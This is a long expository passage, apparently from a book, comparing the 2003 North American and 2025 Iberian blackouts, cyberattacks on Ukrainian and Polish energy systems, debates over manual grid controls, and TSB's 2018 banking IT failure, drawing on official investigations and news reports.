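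The operators' mistake is easier to understand given that each caller had one odd piece of evidence, while their whole control system showed nothing wrong. They also had trouble combining their information because they kept separate handwritten logs, one of them worked across the hall from the others, and the room had no large wall map to show which lines were out. None had practised for an emergency on a simulator.

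At 3.42 pm an operator finally told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". They discussed fully restarting the system, which would probably have fixed the alarms, as it did early the next morning. But the operators would have had even less information during the restart, and they thought the grid was in too much danger for that.

### The chance to stop it

The operators could still have tried to save the grid by cutting off some customers to relieve the overloaded lines. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4.06 pm could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load and a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. The Task Force was not entirely consistent about the deadline, as it also accepted that a cut of this size might have been too late by 3.46 pm.

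Operators at FirstEnergy and MISO had the authority to do this, but none of them understood the situation well enough to use it. Even with working alarms, FirstEnergy's manual fallback would have been weak. The company could disconnect few customers directly from its control room, and its plan for rotating power cuts depended on calling staff out to work the switches. It also had no automatic equipment to cut off customers when the voltage fell.

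At 4.05 pm and 57 seconds the Sammis-Star power line disconnected, closing the last large route into northern Ohio from the south-east of the state. Its relay had responded to an overload, not to contact with a tree. The relay was designed to recognise a distant short circuit by high current and low voltage, and the overload had produced both. The relay worked as designed, but it removed a line that the grid badly needed.

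Power then had to flow to Cleveland through western Ohio and Michigan. Relays there cut off more lines for the same reason, and each loss put more strain on the rest of the grid. For about three minutes the grid settled after each failure, but from 4.10 pm lines and generators were disconnecting within seconds of each other. By 4.13 pm the blackout had shut down 508 generating units at 265 power plants. The Task Force concluded that nobody can stop a cascade by hand once it has started.

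Most of New England kept its power because it had separated from the failing parts of the grid with enough generation of its own, and automatic equipment cut off some customers quickly enough to balance supply with demand. The relays also protected equipment from damage, even as they spread the blackout. A power station that disconnects in time can usually restart within hours or days, while replacing a burnt-out transformer can take months.

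### Why the voltage rose in Spain

In Ohio, the lines were carrying too much power and the voltage was too low, whereas in Spain in 2025 the voltage was too high and many lines were carrying relatively little power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls the 2025 blackout the first event of its kind.

Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. Frequency is normally the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to manage it locally. They do this with reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

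A power line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. It supplies a fairly steady amount whenever it is switched on, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 100 units and, at a certain current, absorbs 100. At half that current it absorbs only 25, leaving 75 units that push up the voltage unless something else absorbs them.

In Spain that job fell mainly to large conventional power stations, wind and solar plants, and shunt reactors, which are big coils of wire that staff connect to the grid when the voltage is high. Each did less than the grid needed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of the official investigation's findings, reports that some conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly the stations should respond, and owners faced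 no financial penalty if their stations fell short.

Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. If a cloud or a change in market prices halved a solar plant's output, the plant also absorbed half as much reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

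The reactors worked well, but people had to switch them. At 12.32 pm, operators had connected about 58 percent of the available reactor capacity. In a lecture at Cambridge, Bialek (2026) adds that some transformers can correct voltage automatically, but engineers build in a delay so that the transformers do not react to every brief change. He also points out that the rise in voltage was not unexpected.

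Spain's grid also had little margin for high voltage. Elsewhere in Europe, operators normally keep the highest-voltage lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules allowed up to 435, while power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range while some plants were about to disconnect.

### The last minute and a half

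Voltages had begun to vary noticeably at about 10.30 that morning. Shortly after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid for about five minutes, then did so again for about three. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing the flow of electricity between the two countries and reconnecting some lines. This was the agreed procedure, but it left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, and they had not yet reconnected them all.

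Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the panel's 472-page report, gives most of the timings that follow.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
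| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | More wind and solar plants disconnect in several provinces (928 megawatts) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects as the grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further, until the next plant reached its own limit and disconnected too. A relay that disconnects a solar plant protects the plant's equipment, which is sensible for the owner. But when many relays act at the same voltage, the grid loses all those plants when they are most needed. Relays at some plants were set to act below the voltage that the rules required the plants to withstand, or without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

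Household solar panels also disconnected, and their owners began to draw power from the grid instead. Neither the national operator nor the local electricity companies could monitor most of these small systems, so a control room could see that demand was rising but not why.

The Spanish grid's emergency equipment then made things worse. As power plants disconnected, the frequency fell and relays cut off customers, as they were designed to do. But as Bialek explains, those customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them left the lines carrying even less power and raised the voltage further. In Ohio in 2003, by contrast, cutting off customers might have prevented the blackout.

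The operators had 22 seconds between the loss of the transformer near Granada and the moment Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. In that time they would have had to notice the loss, work out that high voltage was the cause, choose a reactor and connect it. A single reactor might not have been enough. The voltage stayed more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, which was too brief to count as a voltage violation on Europe's official scale for grid incidents. The scale requires more than 30 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report.

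### Who was to blame

The panel left the question of fault to the authorities in each country, a decision reflected in the headline of ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). By then the people involved had been arguing for nearly a year.

The Spanish government published its own inquiry in June 2025 and criticised both Red Eléctrica, which operates the national grid, and the power stations. Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations that could control voltage, and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. Some of the stations it did schedule had then absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica replied in its own report that its planning had been adequate and that the blackout would not have happened if the power stations had met their obligations. The stations' owners answered that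 voltage was the grid operator's responsibility.

The panel found through simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports Red Eléctrica's case, since compliant power stations would have provided more of it, but also the power companies' case, since Red Eléctrica could have scheduled more stations or connected more reactors. The panel also warned that some stations might have had permission to depart from the rules. Spain's regulators are also partly responsible, because they set such a generous voltage limit and no penalty for poor performance. The panel included a member from Red Eléctrica, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

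The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a wider political argument in which some questioned Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear power stations, and the government denied that either had exposed the grid to a blackout. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Digital Substation, a trade publication, also interprets the ENTSO-E report as describing a failure to manage voltage rather than a failure of any technology.

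Critics of renewables are right that wind and solar plants were the first to disconnect and that the way these plants handled reactive power made the voltage less stable, though Spanish rules required them to handle it that way. The panel also tested the critics' best-known argument, which is about inertia, the steadying effect of the heavy spinning parts in nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants. It simulated a grid with more inertia and found that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with Europe. More conventional plants might have helped by absorbing reactive power, if they had done it better than the ones that were running.

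### How the power cut reached other services

Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all the electricity the two countries were using. How soon other services failed depended largely on how much energy each had stored, and electric trains and traffic lights had none. The metros in Madrid and Lisbon stopped, and Spanish rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains.

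Many shops could no longer take cards. A card payment needs a working terminal, a working bank computer and a connection between them. The banks had generators for their data centres, but corner shops had no backup power for their tills. People with banknotes could still buy food and batteries where shops stayed open. Mobile phones worked at first because the masts had batteries, but coverage faded during the afternoon as the batteries ran down. People therefore became unable to call for help several hours into the blackout, when they were more likely to need it.

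Water generally lasted longer, because much of it was stored uphill from the people who drank it. The main exceptions were tall buildings that use electric pumps to reach the upper floors. The 2003 blackout disrupted water supplies more than the 2025 one did. Pumping stations in Cleveland and Detroit lost power, and about four million people in the Detroit area had to boil their tap water for several days, for the same reasons as in Minnesota in 2026.

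Hospitals in Spain and Portugal switched to generators and postponed routine treatment. People who depended on medical equipment at home were in more danger. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes. Three of the dead were from one family in Galicia, who had apparently been using a generator to run a breathing machine.

A count of this kind includes only deaths that somebody noticed and connected with the power cut. It would probably miss a man with heart disease who died after climbing ten flights of stairs. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell looked for such deaths after the 2003 blackout by comparing the number of people who died in New York City with the number normally expected. They estimated about 90 additional deaths. Deaths from disease rose by an estimated 25 percent, with a plausible range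 of 12 to 41 percent, so the true number could be well above or below 90. We cannot simply apply their result to Spain, because New York's blackout came during hot August weather, while in Spain the weather was mild and most people had power again by the next morning.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start without outside power, a procedure called a black start. Hydroelectric stations are especially useful because their water is already stored behind the dam, and a battery or small generator can open the gates. The first station sends power along a nearby line to start another station, and engineers gradually reconnect customers.

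Each of these small restarted grids, which engineers call islands, has to balance its own supply and demand. If engineers connect a large town too early, the frequency falls and the island may collapse. If they connect too few customers, the lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, much as they did before the blackout. Engineers can safely join two islands only when the islands are synchronized.

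ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the European Union's energy regulators' agency, reported that Spain and Portugal also received power through the connections with France and Morocco. Eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, were running in Spain by 3.30 pm, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to start others failed in several places, including Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, so engineers restored power there from neighbouring regions. Portugal reconnected to the rest of Europe at 6.36 pm, and its operator had restored the whole transmission grid by 12.22 am. Spain's transmission grid was restored at about 4 am, some 15 and a half hours after the blackout began.

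People can direct the restart of a grid because it happens slowly, but they have to be able to talk to each other. Power Magazine reports that the phone systems of local electricity companies and power stations failed, although those of the national operators kept working. Some black-start generators, which can start without power from the grid, were also hard to start. The operators struggled to keep islands, the separately powered sections of the grid, stable because they could not control all the wind and solar plants within them. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years.

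North America took longer to recover in 2003. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week, partly because its nuclear reactors were slow to restart. The Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between 4 and 10 billion dollars.

### Not knowing and not having time

FirstEnergy's operators had an hour in which they might have acted, but for most of it they did not know anything was wrong. Spain's operators knew the voltage was unsteady and had been working on the grid's problems all morning, but once plants began to disconnect they had no time to respond. Better alarms, a wall map and more training would have helped in Ohio, but they would not have been much use in Spain in the last 22 seconds.

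The contrast is not perfect. Even if FirstEnergy's operators had understood their situation, they might not have been able to disconnect enough customers by hand. Spain's operators could not see the household solar panels or the relay settings that were about to disconnect so many plants. They also had more than 22 seconds to act if we count from earlier in the event. They had hours to schedule another power station, and about ten minutes after the second swing to reconnect reactors.

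When a failure happens too fast for people to respond, they can control it only through decisions they made beforehand. In Spain, people had chosen the voltage at which each plant would disconnect and decided that staff would switch the shunt reactors by hand. These were ordinary engineering and regulatory decisions, and people could have changed any of them in the years before the 2025 blackout.

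Manual operation protected water customers in 2026, but reliance on manual switching was one of the causes of Spain's 2025 blackout, and the panel recommended replacing it with automatic control. A utility that keeps more work manual for safety could make its grid more dangerous if that work has to be done in seconds.

### What changed afterwards

The reliability rules that FirstEnergy broke in 2003 were voluntary. The Task Force listed seven violations by FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators, but NERC had no power to punish anyone. The Task Force called for mandatory rules with penalties and for better operator training, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). A year after the blackout, its American and Canadian leaders published a progress report that identified major challenges still ahead, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing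 Power Outage Risk* (2004).

FirstEnergy installed GE's corrections and hurried to replace the alarm system with one from another company, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. The most important change, compulsory standards, took longer. Congress passed a law allowing them in 2005, and they took effect in 2007, with fines of up to a million dollars a day. They include rules on keeping trees away from large power lines, for which NERC previously had no standard. No North American blackout since 2003 has affected as many people, but blackouts on that scale were already so rare that two decades without one is only modest evidence that the rules work.

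After the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was due to start using renewable plants to control voltage from the last quarter of that year, according to EPRI. In the meantime, it kept more gas-fired power stations running, which made the grid steadier and electricity more expensive. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts, that grid operators check the relay settings at power plants, and that new emergency systems respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also recommended that operators and important power stations have phones that work for at least 24 hours without the public network.

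All of this is possible with existing technology. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, as NERC's rules were in 2003, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

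## Electricity under attack: Ukraine, Poland and the return to manual switching

The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 were accidents, so nobody was trying to stop engineers from restoring power. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and sabotaged the equipment that the electricity companies would normally have used to restore it. Crews still restored power within about six hours by driving to substations and switching it back on by hand.

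### The attack on three companies

At a substation, transformers change the voltage, and heavy switches called circuit breakers connect or disconnect the lines. A dispatcher in a distant control room can open a breaker by clicking on a diagram. The three Ukrainian companies were distributors, which carry electricity from the national grid to homes and businesses, and the attackers used the dispatchers' own screens to open their breakers.

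The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls the outage the first publicly acknowledged one caused by a cyberattack, and reports that the attackers had begun at least six months earlier. Employees opened infected email attachments, and the attackers then collected the passwords that staff used to reach the control system remotely.

At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, a company in western Ukraine, an operator saw the cursor move across his screen by itself and open a breaker. He grabbed the mouse but could not regain control, and the attackers logged him out and changed his password, as Kim Zetter recounted in *Wired* in March 2016. The attackers reportedly took at least 27 substations offline, according to Packt's *Analysis of a real-world cyber-physical attack*. Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who had not known that anything was wrong, the Ukrainian operators could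 see the problem but could no longer control the breakers from their computers.

The attackers then tried to prolong the outage. They corrupted the built-in software of the devices that carry commands to the breakers, so the control rooms could not have closed the breakers even after expelling the intruders. They also erased hard drives and switched off backup power to a server room and a telephone system. Kfir's *Analysis of the Ukrainian Outage* (2016) adds that customers could not report the outage because the call centre had failed. Others later found that the attackers had flooded it with bogus calls.

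Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, compiled it from public information. SANS had already concluded with high confidence that the attack was deliberate and coordinated, based partly on statements by the power companies.

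The number of people affected is less certain. *Lights Out Who's Next* (2020), a security company's white paper, says that most reports give 225,000 customers, but that the security company ESET counted around 700,000 people in the Ivano-Frankivsk region alone. A customer is usually a household or a business, so there should be more people than customers. But Kfir gives only 80,000 customers for Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which serves that region. ESET's figure would mean nearly nine people per customer, so it is probably too high.

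### How crews restored the power

The companies first gave up remote control to stop the attackers from opening the breakers again. Crews then drove to the substations and closed the breakers on site. Dispatchers normally direct this work by telephone because the order in which breakers are closed matters. When power returns to a street after a winter outage of several hours, the heaters and refrigerators all start at the same time and may draw much more electricity than before. Reconnecting too many streets at once can trip the breaker again.

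The national grid was still running, so the crews did not have to restart any power stations. A street had electricity again as soon as somebody closed the breakers between it and the grid. The attackers had also left the heavy equipment intact. For both reasons, the job was much easier than restarting the Spanish grid.

Manual switching still took a lot of people. If each substation needed 40 minutes of driving and 20 minutes of work, a single crew would have taken 27 hours to visit 27 substations, while nine crews could have done it in three hours.

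People often credit the quick recovery to Ukraine's older equipment. Soviet engineers had designed much of the network for staff to operate on site, and the companies had added remote control later. The hand controls still worked, and the companies employed crews who knew how to use them. This explanation is plausible, but no modern network suffered the same attack, so there is no direct comparison. Modern breakers usually have local controls too, so a modern company would more probably run short of people than of hand controls, especially if it had cut its field staff because remote control worked so well.

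Power returned within hours, but Zetter reported that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Breakers at 16 substations did not respond to remote commands because the attackers had ruined the devices that relayed them. Keeping one person at each of those substations around the clock would take about 67 full-time employees. A company could save money by sending crews only when something went wrong, but customers would then wait longer for power after storms.

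Protective relays at the substations could still isolate short circuits without the control room, so withdrawing only the remote control was tolerable.

### The automated attack on Kyiv

A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers opened the breakers at a large transmission substation north of Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of the electricity it was using at that hour. Staff restored the supply by hand in just over an hour.

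This time the attackers apparently used software that could issue the commands itself. ESET named it Industroyer, and the security company Dragos called it CrashOverride. It could communicate in several standard formats that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to click on each breaker. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) says only that the malware was "reportedly used" in the attack.

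Automation is useful to attackers, as it is to grid companies, because software could send the same commands to a hundred substations at once. A few people using a mouse can open only so many breakers before somebody stops them. However, the 2016 attack, which used software to open breakers, affected one substation and caused a much shorter outage than the 2015 attack, in which people opened them with a mouse.

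The software also included a component for disabling protective relays, but mistakes in its code kept it from working. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had expected staff to restore power by hand. If the relays had been disabled without anyone noticing, the next fault or surge might have damaged equipment that would take months to replace. Slowik inferred this plan from the code, so we can't be sure the attackers had it. But manual recovery does have this weakness, because a crew that can close a breaker by hand still relies on a relay to open it in a fraction of a second, and a crew in a hurry may not check that the relay works.

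### Poland, 29 December 2025

Nine years later, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to wreck equipment across the Polish energy sector in a single day. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyberattacks, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant that heats nearly half a million customers' homes. Researchers blamed hackers working for the Russian state but disagreed about which agency employed them.

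At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid. These usually have no staff. Each had a firewall with a remote login page that was open to the internet and required only a password. Many devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some remote terminal units, making them restart endlessly, and tried to delete every file on others. CERT Polska thinks the attackers at least partly automated this work, because they damaged the devices in order of network address.

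The farms kept generating electricity because the ruined units only carried readings and commands, and the turbines and solar panels had their own controllers. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but customers noticed nothing. The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

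A wind farm that generates power but does not respond to operators' commands would be more of a problem after a blackout, as Spanish engineers found in 2025. In two cases in Poland, the attackers also disabled relays, which would have left those farms with less protection against a short circuit.

Security software at the large heat and power plant blocked the attackers' attempt to erase its computers. They did more harm at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped its programmable logic controllers and locked them with a password, shutting down a steam turbine and the equipment that treats the plant's water. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of their programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

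The plant's staff recovered without knowing they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, so everyone assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff began repairs at about 7.30 am, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10.10 and might have been able to stop the controllers again. Resetting the controllers also erased records that investigators later needed, but it was still a reasonable choice because heating was more urgent in late December than preserving the records.

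### Why many small sites change the problem

The attackers got into the smaller heating plant through a wind farm. The wind farm's router had a SIM card for a private mobile network, which the distribution company used to communicate with its remote sites. The network let any device on it contact any other, and one of those devices was a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route, but it found that many Polish organisations had set up their private networks in the same way. A small site may therefore be worth attacking for the access it gives to other sites, even if losing its electricity would have little effect.

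Small sites are also slow to repair. A large power station has engineers on site, but after an attack like the one in Poland, somebody has to drive to each wind farm with a replacement for the ruined device. The manual switching that restored power at a Ukrainian substation would not help much, because the farm is already running and lacks only communication. In *Poland energy sector cyber incident highlights OT and ICS security gaps*, American agencies advise operators to plan for devices that an attacker has made unusable. Thirty farms may need thirty spares, and suppliers may not have that many in stock.

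On the other hand, losing any one small site matters less. Jon Saltmarsh of Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation, makes this case in *Energy on the front line* (Blackman, 2026). He compares losing a single 3.2-gigawatt nuclear station with losing part of the same capacity spread over 100 generators, and points out that Ukraine's grid has become more resilient since the Russian invasion by adding renewable energy.

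His comparison works well if the generators fail independently. Suppose each of the 100 has a 5 percent chance of being out of service. On average 5 would be out, a loss of 160 megawatts, and more than 10 would be out only about 1 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that they all share a password, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of using it to stop them all. The average loss is still 160 megawatts, but there is now a 1-in-20 chance of losing the full 3.2 gigawatts.

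Ukraine's experience since 2022 mainly supports the view that spreading generation across many sites protects a country when each site has to be attacked separately. One missile can destroy a large power station, but destroying a hundred small ones takes a hundred missiles. Hackers can reuse the same software on many sites, so spreading generation protects against them only if an attacker who gets into one site cannot easily get into the rest, which was not true of the Polish farms.

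### The British power plant

The weakest evidence in this group comes from Britain, where a cyberattack reportedly shut down a small power plant for four days in July 2026. The Sunday Telegraph first reported the attack in late August. According to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, The Telegraph believed it was the first hack to shut down a British power plant.

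The government confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but said it had never put the wider energy system at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Officials did not name the plant or publicly say what type it was. The claim that Iranian-linked hackers were responsible came from the newspapers. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* notes that the Financial Times had carried a similar account, though both papers may have relied on the same officials.

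Later reports added details from anonymous sources. Blackman describes the plant as a gas-fired "peaker", which stands idle most of the time and starts quickly when electricity is scarce. The Guardian's *UK's small power plants face continued cyber risk after Iran-linked hack* also reports that it was a small gas plant. It cites an industry source who had heard about the official briefing and confirmed that the plant was offline for about four days.

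Nobody has publicly explained why the plant stopped. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* says the hackers may have reached the controls, or the owner may have disconnected the plant as a precaution while technicians dealt with the intrusion. An anonymous security expert told Blackman that the hackers seemed to have taken over a programmable logic controller through the internet, much as others had at American water utilities that month. If the owner shut the plant down voluntarily, the four days are better evidence of how long a cautious owner needs to trust a machine again than of what the hackers could do.

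The electricity was easy to replace. A government source quoted by Ynetnews called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". But Britain has an estimated 300 such plants, according to Blackman, and local generators and batteries total up to 7 gigawatts. Britain's grid operator plans for the sudden loss of about 1.8 gigawatts. To exceed that, an attacker would have to stop about 90 plants of 20 megawatts at once, which would be difficult unless many of them shared a weakness.

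Many of these plants are too small for the security rules that apply to large power stations. In March 2026 the UK government cited the attack on Poland when it proposed minimum protections for every company licensed by Ofgem, the energy regulator. The Guardian reports that the new standards do not have to take effect until the end of 2030 and that the hack has not changed the timetable.

### The proposal for manual and analogue controls

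Ukraine's recovery inspired US senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho to introduce the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, a proposal to make American grids a little less digital. King has made similar warnings about water, and Axios reports that he told Congress five years ago that the United States was the most wired country in the world and the most vulnerable.

Congress passed a version of the act in December 2019 as part of a defence spending law. The act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteers from the energy industry to find weaknesses and test ways of isolating the most important equipment, including analogue devices and manual controls. It did not require any company to install a switch.

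The Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, had already shown that manual switching might not be enough, because closing breakers by hand cannot repair a broken generator. In a 2007 test known as Aurora, its engineers repeatedly disconnected and reconnected a diesel generator at the wrong moments. While disconnected, the generator drifted out of step with the grid, and each reconnection wrenched it back into step so violently that it broke within minutes.

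The laboratory's engineers later developed a method that starts with the damage a company could least withstand. They work out how an attacker might cause it, then look for a physical change that would prevent it. For the generator, a separate device can keep the breaker from closing while the machine is out of step. If the device has no connection to the network, a hacker who takes over the control room cannot turn it off.

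Analogue equipment can be as automatic as digital equipment. In an older kind of protective relay, the current turns a metal disc, and a larger current turns it faster until it closes a contact and trips the breaker. This relay has no software to corrupt, but it also keeps no detailed record, cannot signal a fault in itself, and needs a technician to test it by hand. A digital relay does the work of several old ones and checks itself. Replacing digital relays with disc relays would give up some everyday reliability for protection against a rare attack.

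Manual control costs more, mainly in wages. Blackman reports that peakers, small plants that run only when needed to meet demand, make economic sense only if their owners run them remotely. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at each of 300 plants would take about 1,260 full-time employees. If each employee cost £60,000 a year, the total would be about £76 million a year, and they would spend most of their time watching machines that were switched off. Staff who visited only when needed would cost much less, but they would arrive too late for the sudden shortages that peakers are meant to cover.

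Manual switching can also be dangerous, because someone who closes the wrong breaker can electrocute a colleague working on the line. Companies can reduce the risk with practice, but this takes crews away from repairs.

The most serious objection is that nobody can balance a modern grid by hand. The Ukrainian distributors did not have to try, because the national grid operator was still matching supply to demand. Dispatchers could once get more electricity by telephoning a few large power stations, and they still can where those stations exist. To get 300 megawatts from 20-megawatt peakers, the small plants that run when demand is high, they would have to call 15 plants that have no staff on site. Solar farms and batteries are even harder to manage by hand because they feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current by switching thousands of times a second.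 A person can turn an inverter off but cannot do this switching manually.

These objections rule out a grid run entirely by hand, which King and Risch did not propose. They are much weaker against keeping hand controls at substations, where crews have minutes or hours to act, and independent safety devices on equipment that would take months to replace. The Energy Department moved in that direction in 2022 with a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering," in which designers limit the physical harm that a hacked control system could do.

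Hand controls add little to the price of a breaker that a grid company is buying anyway, but the company must also pay every year for a crew that can reach 27 substations on a winter evening, even if nobody attacks. This expense is easier to justify where storms are common, because the same crew repairs fallen lines. It would be harder to justify in a calm climate, especially if the company's remote controls had worked perfectly for a decade.

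## Banking: software faults at TSB and JPMorgan Chase, and failures at shared suppliers

Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by closing breakers by hand, but bank staff can do little for a customer whose account they can't open. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over one weekend. Up to 1.9 million customers then couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The customers' records had moved across correctly, and no attacker had caused the failure.

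### A move with no way back

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer system. *Final Notice* (2022), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explained why it was fining TSB, describes that system as stable and resilient. But TSB's contract to use it would end in 2024, and TSB wanted more freedom to change its own software. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB onto its own system, Proteo.

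Proteo worked well in Spain, but TSB needed a British version. Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, assembled one from 221 applications in new data centres, with help from 85 outside companies. TSB gave the project two years, although nobody in Britain had built a new banking platform in under three. When the project fell behind, TSB decided to draw up a new plan. Nine days later it announced a new date, although the plan was unfinished.

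TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and moved nearly everything else on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* reports that Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to review the failure, called a single move the fastest, cheapest and least complex method. Moving customers in groups would have been awkward, because someone with a current account and a mortgage might have had them on different systems.

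The drawback was that the FCA judged a return to the Lloyds system "essentially impossible". TSB had to give up its long-term right to that system to leave, and Lloyds' copy would stay usable only very briefly after the move. By Sunday evening TSB could not withdraw its new system, however badly it worked, because nothing else could run the bank.

### The test that TSB skipped

The new system ran in two data centres at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under a heavy load, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, adds that TSB made this decision informally, kept no record of it and did not refer it to more senior managers.

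TSB left out a heavy test because some services were already running in the new data centres and the test might have disrupted them. It did not weigh the risk of leaving the test out. TSB had paid for a second data centre to protect itself from outages. The specification required the two data centres to be identical, but parts of them had different settings, as TSB (2019) later acknowledged. The mismatch made customers' online sessions fail, which contributed to the outage.

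The board's papers included a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. The final test report, which staff finished on the afternoon before the board met, mentioned that the tests had covered only one data centre. A separate memo about the testing did not highlight this. According to BBC News, Slaughter and May also found that the system went live with more than 2,000 known defects, of which the board had heard about 800. The count may be rough, because the firm met "obstacles and difficulties" in analysing the defects, according to Tech Monitor.

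TSB's board did not accept all of the review. It said the evidence at the time had indicated that the bank was ready, citing nine successful rehearsals and early moves, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The pilot had about one tester for every 3,000 customers, which is enough to check whether a payment works but not whether a million people can log in on a Monday morning. Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that SABIS had "rolled the dice" on the tests and that nobody had told him. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620, according to its *Final Notice* (2023).

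### Why the phones and branches failed too

On Monday 23 April customers made about 900,000 attempts to log in. The FCA found that only about 10 percent of attempts on the website succeeded, while the success rate on the mobile app rose from 65 to 80 percent during the day. Once customers had logged in, 59 percent of payments on the website and 48 percent on the app still failed. If the two problems were independent, a customer trying to pay a bill on the website had about a 4 percent chance of succeeding at the first attempt.

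Customers who could not get online phoned the bank. TSB had prepared for up to 50 percent more calls than usual and received 69,000 by 2 p.m. Wrong settings had also left it with only a quarter of the phone lines it should have had. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70 percent hung up. Other customers went to branches, all 550 of which had problems. The software kept crashing, and staff had trouble checking cards, reading cheques and printing withdrawal slips.

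The FCA calls this a cascade, since each broken service sent its customers to the next one. But the phones and branches would have had trouble even without the extra customers, because they depended on the same new system. For most purposes, the branch was not a manual fallback for the app, though a customer might reasonably have thought it was.

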